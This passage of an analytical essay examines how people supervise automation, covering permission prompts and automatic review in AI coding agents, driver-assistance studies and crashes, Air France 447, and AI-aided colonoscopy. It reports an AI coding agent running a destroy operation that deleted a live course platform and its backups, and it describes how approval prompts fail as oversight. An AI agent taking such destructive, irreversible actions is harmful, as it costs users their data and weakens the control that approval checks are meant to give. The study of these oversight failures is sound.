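Better records could show which interpretation is right. *The Permission Prompt Is a UX Bug* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, proposes measuring how long people take to approve each prompt and treating a growing share of approvals under about 0.8 seconds as a warning. It also proposes breaking down approval rates by type of action.

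A user who approves a prompt very quickly probably didn't read it carefully, but a slow approval doesn't prove that the user read it, since they may have been away from the screen. Comparing approval times across prompts would be more informative than averaging them. A user who supervises selectively should take longer over a deletion than over a test run, and longer still on an unfamiliar machine, while one who has stopped checking should take about the same time over every prompt.

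If users supervise selectively, they should also turn approvals back on when they move from a practice project to a live system. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to see whether they do. This would also show whether experience changes people or whether heavy users were different from the start.

A useful record of an interruption would show what the agent was doing at the time and whether any harm had already happened. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in. If so, experienced users, who interrupt more often than new users, should also stop a larger share of harmful actions. The most direct test would be to repeat the tester experiment with developers who agree in advance to have it run in their own projects, and to compare new users with experienced ones.

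Both readings could be true of one person. Someone who checks only the tasks that look difficult is supervising selectively, but she has stopped looking at routine deletions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often harm occurred when people approved actions themselves and when an automatic check approved them. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm (deleting rows from a live database counted as a 7), and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

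Harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. The developer's lost database would count as such harm, since she approved the deletion of the live database but never asked for it.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flag. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with serious harm in 10 of each. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the risk was identical. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

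Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some harmful actions in the manual group may have run without a prompt because a user's own rule allowed them. Automatic review ignores the broadest of those rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking actions that nobody in the manual group was asked about. A tool without automatic review could get that part of the benefit by refusing to accept those broad rules.

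The direction of the gap is more believable than its size, because the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested and its direction matches the result of the tester experiment. It is weak evidence about trust, however. The sessions show that manual approval failed to stop some serious harm, but the published figures don't include how long anyone looked at the command or what they thought it would do.

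### The same drivers with two different systems

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). The interviews averaged well over an hour. All the drivers had Autopilot, a partial driving automation system meant for motorways. About 82% also had FSD Beta, an unfinished test version that extended partial automation to city streets. The table shows how many drivers brought up each subject.

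| | Autopilot | FSD Beta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complacency, with eyes off the road | 46 | 0 |
| Driving with no hands on the wheel | 21 | 2 |
| Mind wandering or falling asleep | 15 | 0 |
| Less work than ordinary driving | 73 | 0 |
| More work than ordinary driving | 0 | 25 |

One driver went 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another was chatting on a familiar road, then looked ahead and saw a giant block of Styrofoam in the lane. The car ran over it without reacting. A driver using FSD Beta reported taking over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. One driver who used both systems estimated paying 80% of normal attention with Autopilot and 200% with FSD Beta.

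Since most of these people drove with both systems, the contrast can't just be between careless and careful drivers. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity. They had noticed that one system made frequent mistakes and the other seldom did, and they watched the first more closely. But a driver who sensibly relaxes with the better system is then unprepared for something like the Styrofoam.

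Other differences could explain much of the contrast. City streets demand more attention than motorways, whether the driver or the system is steering. The drivers had used Autopilot for 27 months on average and FSD Beta for 8. Tesla had given people with high safety scores, among others, early access to FSD Beta and had warned them in writing not to become complacent. Some drivers might also have been reluctant to admit being inattentive while using a system they had promised to watch.

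The numbers don't show how common complacency is among Tesla drivers in general. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited participants through online forums and owners' groups, 91% of them were men, and the most common occupation was engineer. The researchers also counted what people mentioned, so a driver who never mentioned looking away may still have done it.

Professional safety drivers, whose job is to supervise unreliable cars, describe habits like those of the FSD Beta users. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises interviews that Chu and colleagues held with 26 of these drivers. They learned to steer or brake in anticipation, took over early, and relied on what colleagues told them about the system's weaknesses. Mukherjee and colleagues note that such workarounds can hide a system's defects from its manufacturer.

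Close watching may prevent many of the crashes that an unreliable system would otherwise cause, but the driver has to catch its errors far more often, so a worse system is not necessarily safer. Drivers compared FSD Beta to a "drunk toddler", and some took breaks from it because using it was so tiring.

A failure can also make someone who uses a good system more attentive. One driver trusted Autopilot a little too much at first, then hit some debris on the road, was frightened, and concluded, "I'm not a passenger." The interview doesn't show how long this caution lasted, and drivers in Ebinger's simulator went back to their old habits within minutes.

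### Distraction compared with what?

Interviews depend on what people remember and admit, so other researchers have put cameras in cars. Comparing video of drivers with the automation on and off can be misleading, because drivers choose when to use it. If they switch it off in heavy traffic, when they are also least likely to pick up a phone, automation will appear to increase distraction even if it has no effect.

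For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent cars with partial automation for six to eight weeks to 30 commuters who had never used it. They told each driver to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week, and compared that day with another day of similar weather when the driver could use it freely. The people coding the video first worked with tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on.

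Drivers showed more signs of fatigue, texted more and did more secondary activities overall when using automation than when they chose to drive by hand. But when automated driving was compared with driving on days when drivers were told to keep automation off, these differences were all small enough to be due to chance. Only listening to the radio was reliably more common with automation, and it poses little danger.

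The result is more convincing because the comparison was still slightly biased against automation. Days without automation included the difficult traffic in which drivers would have turned it off, while the automated stretches were mostly easier. Even so, 30 drivers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. They also had training and an hour of supervised practice, and they knew a camera was pointed at them.

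Cooper and colleagues also found support for both readings of the coding data. Drivers were selective, using automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. But among drivers who received warnings for taking their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Some drivers treated them as a nuisance and silenced them with light pressure on the wheel or a glance ahead.

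Phone use rose over the weeks too, whether the automation was on or off, so an increase in distraction over several weeks isn't enough to show that people have come to trust the automation more. Drivers were perhaps getting used to the car or to the camera.

### What drivers learn in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found larger changes in its work with MIT's AgeLab. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for a month. Drivers using the partial automation were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS had corrected these figures after finding errors in the video coding. The starting rate behind such a large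 ratio can be very low. A rise from 0.5% to 8.5% of the time, for example, would be 17-fold.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 29 people driving the same car model. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. In two of the three groups, the difference grew in the second half of the month. The third group's level of distraction was steady but high, at more than 30% of the time.

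Drivers in this study chose when to drive by hand, which is why Cooper's team distrusts this kind of comparison. Their choices could exaggerate the gap between automated and manual driving, but they explain the growth of the gap less well, unless drivers also became choosier about when to use the automation. In Cooper's study, the amount of automated driving stayed about the same from week to week. On balance, some drivers probably do watch less as the weeks go by, though how much less is uncertain.

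In a second study, IIHS and AgeLab researchers lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. When Autopilot couldn't detect hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it sounded louder alarms, then stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles.

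From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations to the louder alarms fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and how small a nudge the sensor would register. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel around the time of a reminder more than they had at first. Part of the increase in reminders may be harmless, because in about half of all warnings the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

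These drivers quickly gained a good understanding of how the reminder worked. They had thousands of chances to practise, with feedback within seconds each time, but hardly any chance to learn where Autopilot fails.

### Whether people can still take over

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to take over the job. Nineteen of the drivers whom Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed mentioned losing skill or feeling uneasy in an ordinary car. One recalled being so frightened on a road trip in a friend's car that they didn't dare look away from the road. Unease doesn't necessarily make people drive badly, and that driver may have been safer than usual.

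A more objective measure comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

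The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The doctors may have lost some skill at searching, or they may have come to expect a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when there was none. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the second explanation is at least as plausible, and that habit would be easier to correct than a loss of skill.

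However, nobody assigned patients to AI at random. If doctors tended to use the new system for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between the two periods, but the adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. The season or some other change at the four centres could also have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion* treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

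People who are still learning may gain from the same help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures in their independent work than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. Still, it makes sense that on-screen marks would teach beginners where to look but lead experts to search less.

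The Polish doctors were still doing some examinations without help, which kept them in practice. A driver who uses Autopilot on every motorway, or a developer who hasn't written a database command in a year, gets less practice than they did. If the drop in detection was real, such people might do worse when they have to take over, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Why everyday records contain so little about corner cases

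Cooper and colleagues coded video from 124 hours of automated driving. If a dangerous surprise happened once every 1,000 hours on average, the video would have about a 12% chance of including one. The camera studies can therefore show how attentive drivers are on an ordinary day, but not what happens when an inattentive driver needs to act.

Interviews cover more unusual situations, because 103 drivers who have used Autopilot for more than two years on average will have encountered some between them. The reports about the Styrofoam and the debris came from these interviews. But people who stopped trusting the system may have sold the car and left the forums where researchers recruit, and those who had a serious crash may not want to talk about it.

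The products also change while researchers study them. The Volvos in the 2024 IIHS study received two software updates, so the researchers had to split 29 drivers into three groups and couldn't say whether the updates had caused the differences between the groups. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and since August many users have not seen permission prompts by default. An approval rate from this autumn would therefore reflect changes in both the users and the product.

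Corner cases are scarce in most records of everyday use, but coding agents are used so heavily that their logs should contain many. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Outside researchers can't examine most of its logs, though, and Anthropic has a product to sell. Even with access, researchers might not be able to tell which situations were rare, because a record of a developer's approvals wouldn't show, for example, that a settings file was missing from her laptop.

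## What accident investigations show

Accident investigations usually begin with a corner case, which everyday records seldom contain. Investigators can spend years studying a few minutes of events, comparing what a machine did with what its displays showed and how people responded. In the four cases below, people failed in quite different ways, and too much trust was not always the main problem.

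### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the end of the flight from recorders recovered from the ocean floor almost two years after the crash. During the cruise, the autopilot and automatic throttle flew the plane without trouble. Shortly after two in the morning, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit.

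About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The co-pilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and pulled back on his side-stick, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The plane climbed steeply and lost speed.

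The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous warning began because the plane was close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The co-pilot kept raising the nose, and the plane stalled. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was probably too late to recover. The plane hit the sea less than three minutes after that, and everyone on board died.

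Overtrust in the autopilot explains little of this, because it would have made the crew slow to notice a problem or take over, and they took over immediately. They didn't understand what had gone wrong, and they had never practised flying by hand at that altitude. In the previous six months, the co-pilot at the controls had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so he had probably spent most of those hours watching the automation fly.

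The screen listed consequences of the failed speed measurements, such as the loss of the automatic throttle, but not the failure itself, and the messages changed quickly. Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but without so many messages. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The BEA considers their initial surprise normal for any crew.

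In its new control mode, the plane would have stayed nearly level if the co-pilot had left the nose alone. Instead, he made the plane climb, and the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data that triggered the warning, so it stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could bring the warning back. At least twice, the co-pilot reacted to the warning's return by raising the nose, which silenced the warning again.

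Misplaced trust may still have played a part. The A330's computers normally prevent it from stalling, but they could no longer do so after the speed readings failed. BEA suggests that the other co-pilot may have dismissed the first, brief stall warning because he thought the protection was still working. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, also disappeared and came back, and at one point it indicated that the pilot at the controls should raise the nose. If he followed it despite the stall warning, he showed automation bias.

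The crew also trusted the stall warning too little. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. In earlier incidents, almost all the crews who heard this warning found it surprising and irrelevant. So within a minute, the same two pilots may have trusted one part of the plane too much and another too little.

A good record misled the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities as well as the crew of Air France 447, although the organisations had more time to learn from experience. Other planes had lost their speed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths. Because a procedure existed for this, the organisations considered the risk under control and concentrated on replacing the speed probes. The first aircraft got new probes only two days before the accident. But BEA's study of the earlier incidents suggests that crews never carried out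 the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. Those flights had ended safely for other reasons, so they were not evidence that crews would use it.

### Mountain View

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot crashed while travelling south on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The crash happened near an interchange where an exit lane leaves on the far left, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*.

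GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* describes how a Tesla lost track of the lane lines and followed other lines to the left, into the wedge of unused road between the exit lane and the main lanes. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it was nearly centred between the lines on either side of the wedge, as if the wedge were a lane. It then hit the barrier at the end. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake, and the driver, Walter Huang, neither braked nor steered.

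The crash happened at half past nine in the morning, and Huang could probably have seen the barrier if he had been looking. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. According to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, the investigators also blamed Tesla for checking drivers' attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel. The investigators said Huang would probably have survived if California had repaired a crash cushion in front of the barrier after an earlier collision.

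According to his family, Huang had complained that Autopilot steered towards this same divider. He knew about this corner case from his own experience, but that didn't save him.

One reason may be that a person has to remember a danger at the right moment. Nothing in the car reminded Huang of the divider as he approached it, and someone playing a game is unlikely to remember unprompted. The drivers in Volvo's test-track study also knew their car had limits, and more than a quarter crashed.

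An intermittent fault is also easy to discount. Suppose a commuter's car steers towards a divider on one morning in 20, at random. She has a 46% chance of not seeing this for three working weeks, after which she might think a software update has fixed the problem. If she has corrected the car several times without difficulty, she may also remember the fault as a manageable nuisance. But she was paying attention each time, so she can't infer much about what will happen when she isn't.

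Knowing about a fault is more useful if it leads to a simple habit. A driver who always switches Autopilot off one exit before the divider doesn't have to notice anything as she reaches it, but if she only resolves to be careful there, she has to pay attention every morning. Lee and See found evidence that people can rely sensibly on automation with a known fault, but this is harder when the fault is intermittent and people are doing something else.

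These explanations are guesses, because investigators could recover data from Huang's car but not what he was thinking. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a discussion of the NTSB's findings, stresses the design of the interface between car and driver and calls for minimum standards. That makes sense if Huang knew what he needed to know but nothing in front of him reminded him of it.

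### Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the crash happened just before 10 p.m. on a dry road with street lights. The operator, whose job was to supervise the car, had been in charge of it for about 19 minutes.

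Herzberg was crossing about 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, in a place that Streetsblog USA notes pedestrians had used before. Anyone who knew the road may have been used to seeing people cross there, but KPBS (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design of Uber's system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Smart Cities Dive explains that the software kept changing its classification of her and so couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. At the road's 45 mph speed limit, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 24 metres in 1.2. An operator watching the road would probably have had time to act, but one who waited for the car to react would not.

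Tempe police concluded that the operator had been watching a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised her employer, Uber, which had no formal safety plan for its Arizona tests and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) adds that Herzberg's impairment and her choice of crossing point contributed.

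IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the roughly 18 months before the fatal crash. Most were minor rear-end collisions. Uber had some 40 cars in Tempe, so this works out at roughly one incident per car over that period, and an individual operator might have seen none.

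Even so, it isn't clear how much the operator trusted the car. The fact that she was watching a show proves only that she relied on the car at that moment. She may have believed it could handle anything on the route, or she may have been bored and hardly thought about it. Other professional safety drivers have described watching their cars closely because they expected mistakes. Better information about the software might reduce overconfidence but would do little about boredom.

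### A website deleted with its backups

In the fourth case, described at the beginning, Alexey Grigorev lost his live course platform while using Claude Code. There is no official accident report, so the evidence comes from Grigorev's own account and press coverage.

Grigorev was doing a routine job, removing duplicate cloud resources, and Terraform's "destroy" operation is meant for removing things. But because of a set-up mistake on his new laptop, the operation also covered the live platform. He couldn't have recognized the danger from the word "destroy", which would have been correct for the duplicates alone. He needed to know exactly what the operation would remove. He may also have had only seconds to stop it once it started, as in the PocketOS deletion.

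Grigorev concluded that he had relied too much on the agent. That is probably true, but an accident investigator would also have noted that one operation could reach both the live data and its backups. If the backups had been out of reach, the same misplaced reliance would have done far less damage, just as an intact crash cushion might have saved Huang.

### Ford's BlueCruise crashes

The Mountain View and Tempe accidents happened more than eight years ago, and car makers have since changed their systems. On 31 March 2026, the NTSB published its findings on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both crashes, which happened eight days apart in early 2024 and killed three people.

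In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph at night. A car ahead changed lanes quickly to avoid a stationary Honda, and the Ford hit the Honda. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when a car ahead swerved around two stopped vehicles, and the Ford hit them. Neither driver braked or steered, and neither car did so automatically.

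Volvo's researchers had staged almost the same event on their test track, with a vehicle that swerved to reveal an obstacle. Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled the stationary cars at that speed in the dark. A driver may follow moving traffic on a motorway for hours and see BlueCruise deal with it well, but she learns little from this about how it will respond to a stopped car that suddenly appears in her lane.

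The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was looking at the car's infotainment screen and relied too much on the automation. Ford used a camera to check where drivers looked, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. The camera also couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about trust. Alcohol had impaired the driver, cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and she was probably using her phone. The NTSB traced her distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, but a drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit would be dangerous in any car. The automation may have made her more willing to use her phone, or it may have kept the car in its lane longer than she could have. One crash isn't enough to determine which effect was larger.

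According to Newsday, Ford says that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and that the company monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The Philadelphia driver faces a criminal charge over the deaths, and the case had no trial date when the NTSB released its findings.

### The investigations of Tesla

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) performs in poor visibility. The drivers in Nordhoff's interviews used an earlier test version of FSD, and the current version still requires constant supervision.

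By the time NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in 2026, its summary listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that an engineering analysis typically comes before a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data on whether FSD detects the problem and alerts drivers in time to respond.

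Fog is a danger the driver can see for herself. Sun glare can be more deceptive, because it may blind a camera while the driver, who sits in a different place and may be wearing sunglasses, can still see well. She then depends on the car to warn her. If NHTSA is right that the warning can come too late or not at all, even a driver who understands this weakness may not know when glare is affecting the camera.

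A separate NHTSA investigation concerns reports that Teslas using FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covered 2.9 million vehicles and had grown to 62 complaints by December 2025. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. But Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that many drivers in these accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. These statements are compatible, since a general warning at purchase doesn't tell a driver which traffic light the car will miss.

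In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson identified further deaths in federal records that listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. That doesn't mean the system caused the crash, and parts of the records are blacked out, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it did.

### The Benavides verdict

While regulators were investigating, a jury had to divide responsibility for one death between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

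According to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, the car had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and one of the pedestrians. The driver, McGee, only had to look up to see that the car wasn't stopping, but he was relying on it while his eyes were off the road.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, as Electrek reports, and Tesla appealed.

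Tesla's supporters have concentrated on the punitive damages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at about $129 million, three times the compensation.

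In September, the victims' side replied that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The verdict still stood in November but was not final. On 9 November 2026, Curley reported that Tesla was still asking the appeal court to overturn the award, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

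### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person supervising a machine takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over what went wrong. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that made it.

Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples. In its full report on the accident, BEA describes misleading displays and inadequate training, warns that other crews could react as this crew did, and makes 41 recommendations to public authorities. The opening summary alone could suggest that the pilots were simply incompetent, because five of the six events it lists as leading to the accident are things the crew did or failed to do.

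In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber as a company but later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB divided responsibility more widely, both there and in Mountain View. Investigators trying to prevent another accident have reason to look beyond the driver or operator, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether that person committed a crime.

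But Tesla had told its drivers to stay attentive, and Uber paid its operator to watch the road. McGee didn't need to understand the software to know that he shouldn't take his eyes off the road at 62 mph. Calling him a scapegoat would be odd, because he could have prevented the crash by leaving his phone on the floor or braking before he reached for it.

This is a good reply about McGee's responsibility but a weaker one about Tesla's. A company can foresee that some drivers will ignore a warning, even if it can't predict which ones. Suppose a million people use a system and one in a thousand looks away at the wrong moment each year. Each of those drivers may be at fault, but the company can expect a thousand such lapses every year and decide whether to design for them. The driver and the company can both be at fault, so finding the driver negligent doesn't make the design safe.

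Elish's argument is stronger when the person had no realistic way to prevent the harm. The Air France crew come closer to this than McGee, because they were trying to do their job but lacked the practice and information to do it well. The developer who approves a deletion that looks exactly like dozens of safe ones is somewhere between them. She could have checked where the database name led, but nothing in the prompt gave her a reason to. The log will record her approval, so a permission prompt can make her responsible for an action without making her much better able to judge it.

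### What accidents can't show

Investigators start with a failure and work backwards, so they don't usually see the occasions when people behaved the same way and nothing happened. This can be misleading. The crew of Air France 447 didn't carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, but neither did the crews in the earlier incidents, and they survived. The Air France co-pilot also raised the plane's nose, which is more likely to explain why that flight crashed.

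To measure how much distraction raises the risk of a crash, researchers would have to know how often similar drivers were distracted on similar roads and didn't crash. One group of drivers that IIHS studied was distracted more than 30% of the time while using partial automation. If distraction had no effect on crashes, about three in ten drivers who crashed with that system would still have been distracted at the time. A crash involving a distracted driver therefore doesn't prove that looking away from the road is dangerous, though there is plenty of other evidence that it is.

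Accident counts can't show whether a system is safer than an ordinary driver. NHTSA counted nine crashes in poor visibility among 3.2 million cars, but nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those cars drove in fog or glare, how often FSD managed without help, or how often a driver took over just in time. The count could make FSD look worse than it is because it omits the drives FSD handled alone, or better because it omits the crashes drivers prevented.

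The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on crashes involving partial automation is probably incomplete, partly because manufacturers differ in how they find out about crashes. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that no rule requires cars to record how the automation was operating. In the San Antonio crash, one set of data sent from the Ford stopped about five and a half minutes before the crash, although the car also recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds.

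Even good recordings don't show what a person believed, so when the NTSB describes "overreliance", it has to infer any overtrust from what the driver did.

Hindsight makes such inferences harder because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Many drivers complain about something their cars do, and nobody collects the complaints that came to nothing, so Huang's complaints about the divider may look like a clearer warning now than they were at the time. Grigorev judged his own reliance on the agent after he had lost the database, and he might have called the agent efficient if the same command had removed only the duplicates.

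BEA tried to limit hindsight bias by reconstructing what the pilots could see on their displays at each moment and by examining how other crews had behaved. The second method works only if someone has recorded the near misses. Uber had at least one to learn from, in which a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision. But Arizona's authorities told the NTSB that they had collected no safety information from companies testing self-driving cars.

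## Telling people when the system may fail

Walter Huang and some of Volvo's test drivers knew about their cars' weaknesses and still crashed. But Huang had to remember the danger without a reminder, and the Volvo drivers had only a general list of limits. People might do better if the system marked each doubtful output, if they knew more clearly which situations are hard for it, or if they had some practice with its failures.

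### Lower trust or better resolution

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are wrong. The user reviewing them might get no information about the agent, a general warning that it makes mistakes, or a warning only on doubtful commands.

| | Right commands accepted | Wrong commands accepted | Right commands refused | Wrong commands refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 95% | 90% | 49 | 2 |
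| General warning | 75% | 70% | 245 | 6 |
| Warning on doubtful commands | 95% | 40% | 49 | 12 |

The general warning lowers her acceptance of right and wrong commands equally, by 20 percentage points. She stops four more mistakes but refuses 196 more good commands, or 49 for each extra mistake she stops. She trusts the system less, but the resolution of her trust is as poor as before. The targeted warning improves resolution because she stops ten more mistakes than she did at first and refuses no more good commands.

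A general warning can still be worth giving. If each needless refusal takes 2 minutes, the user spends 98 minutes for each extra mistake she stops, which is well worth it if the mistake would have deleted a live database. When the mistakes are minor, the warning wastes her time, and she will probably start ignoring it.

An experiment that measures only average trust can't distinguish these two effects. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched more than 1,000 papers for attempts to calibrate trust. They left out studies that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation, because whether a rise in trust is good depends on how well the system works. None of the 96 remaining papers reported a field study, so the evidence on these measures comes almost entirely from laboratories and online panels.

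### Showing how sure the system is

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time still doesn't know whether to follow it at a given moment. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a study of this problem using a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. One group of pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group saw a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. Pilots with the display stalled less often because of ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

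An earlier experiment by Sarter and colleagues showed why pilots need such help. Accurate advice about ice improved their flying, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than in the baseline condition. The harm was greatest in unfamiliar icing conditions, where pilots have the least experience to check the advice against. It was also greater when the display gave commands than when it showed the state of the aircraft.

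Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence scores improve resolution in *Beyond Predictions*. They gave 272 people details about Californians, such as age, education and working hours, and asked them to guess whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four groups saw suggestions from an AI that was right in 32 of 40 cases. The first of these four saw only the suggestions. The second also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time, the third saw a confidence score with each suggestion, and the fourth saw how often the AI had been right about similar people.

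The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that the scores were low in four, which was a useful warning, and misleadingly high in the other four. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with the group that saw only its suggestions.

| | AI right | AI wrong, score low | AI wrong, score high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | × 1.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |
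| Confidence score | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

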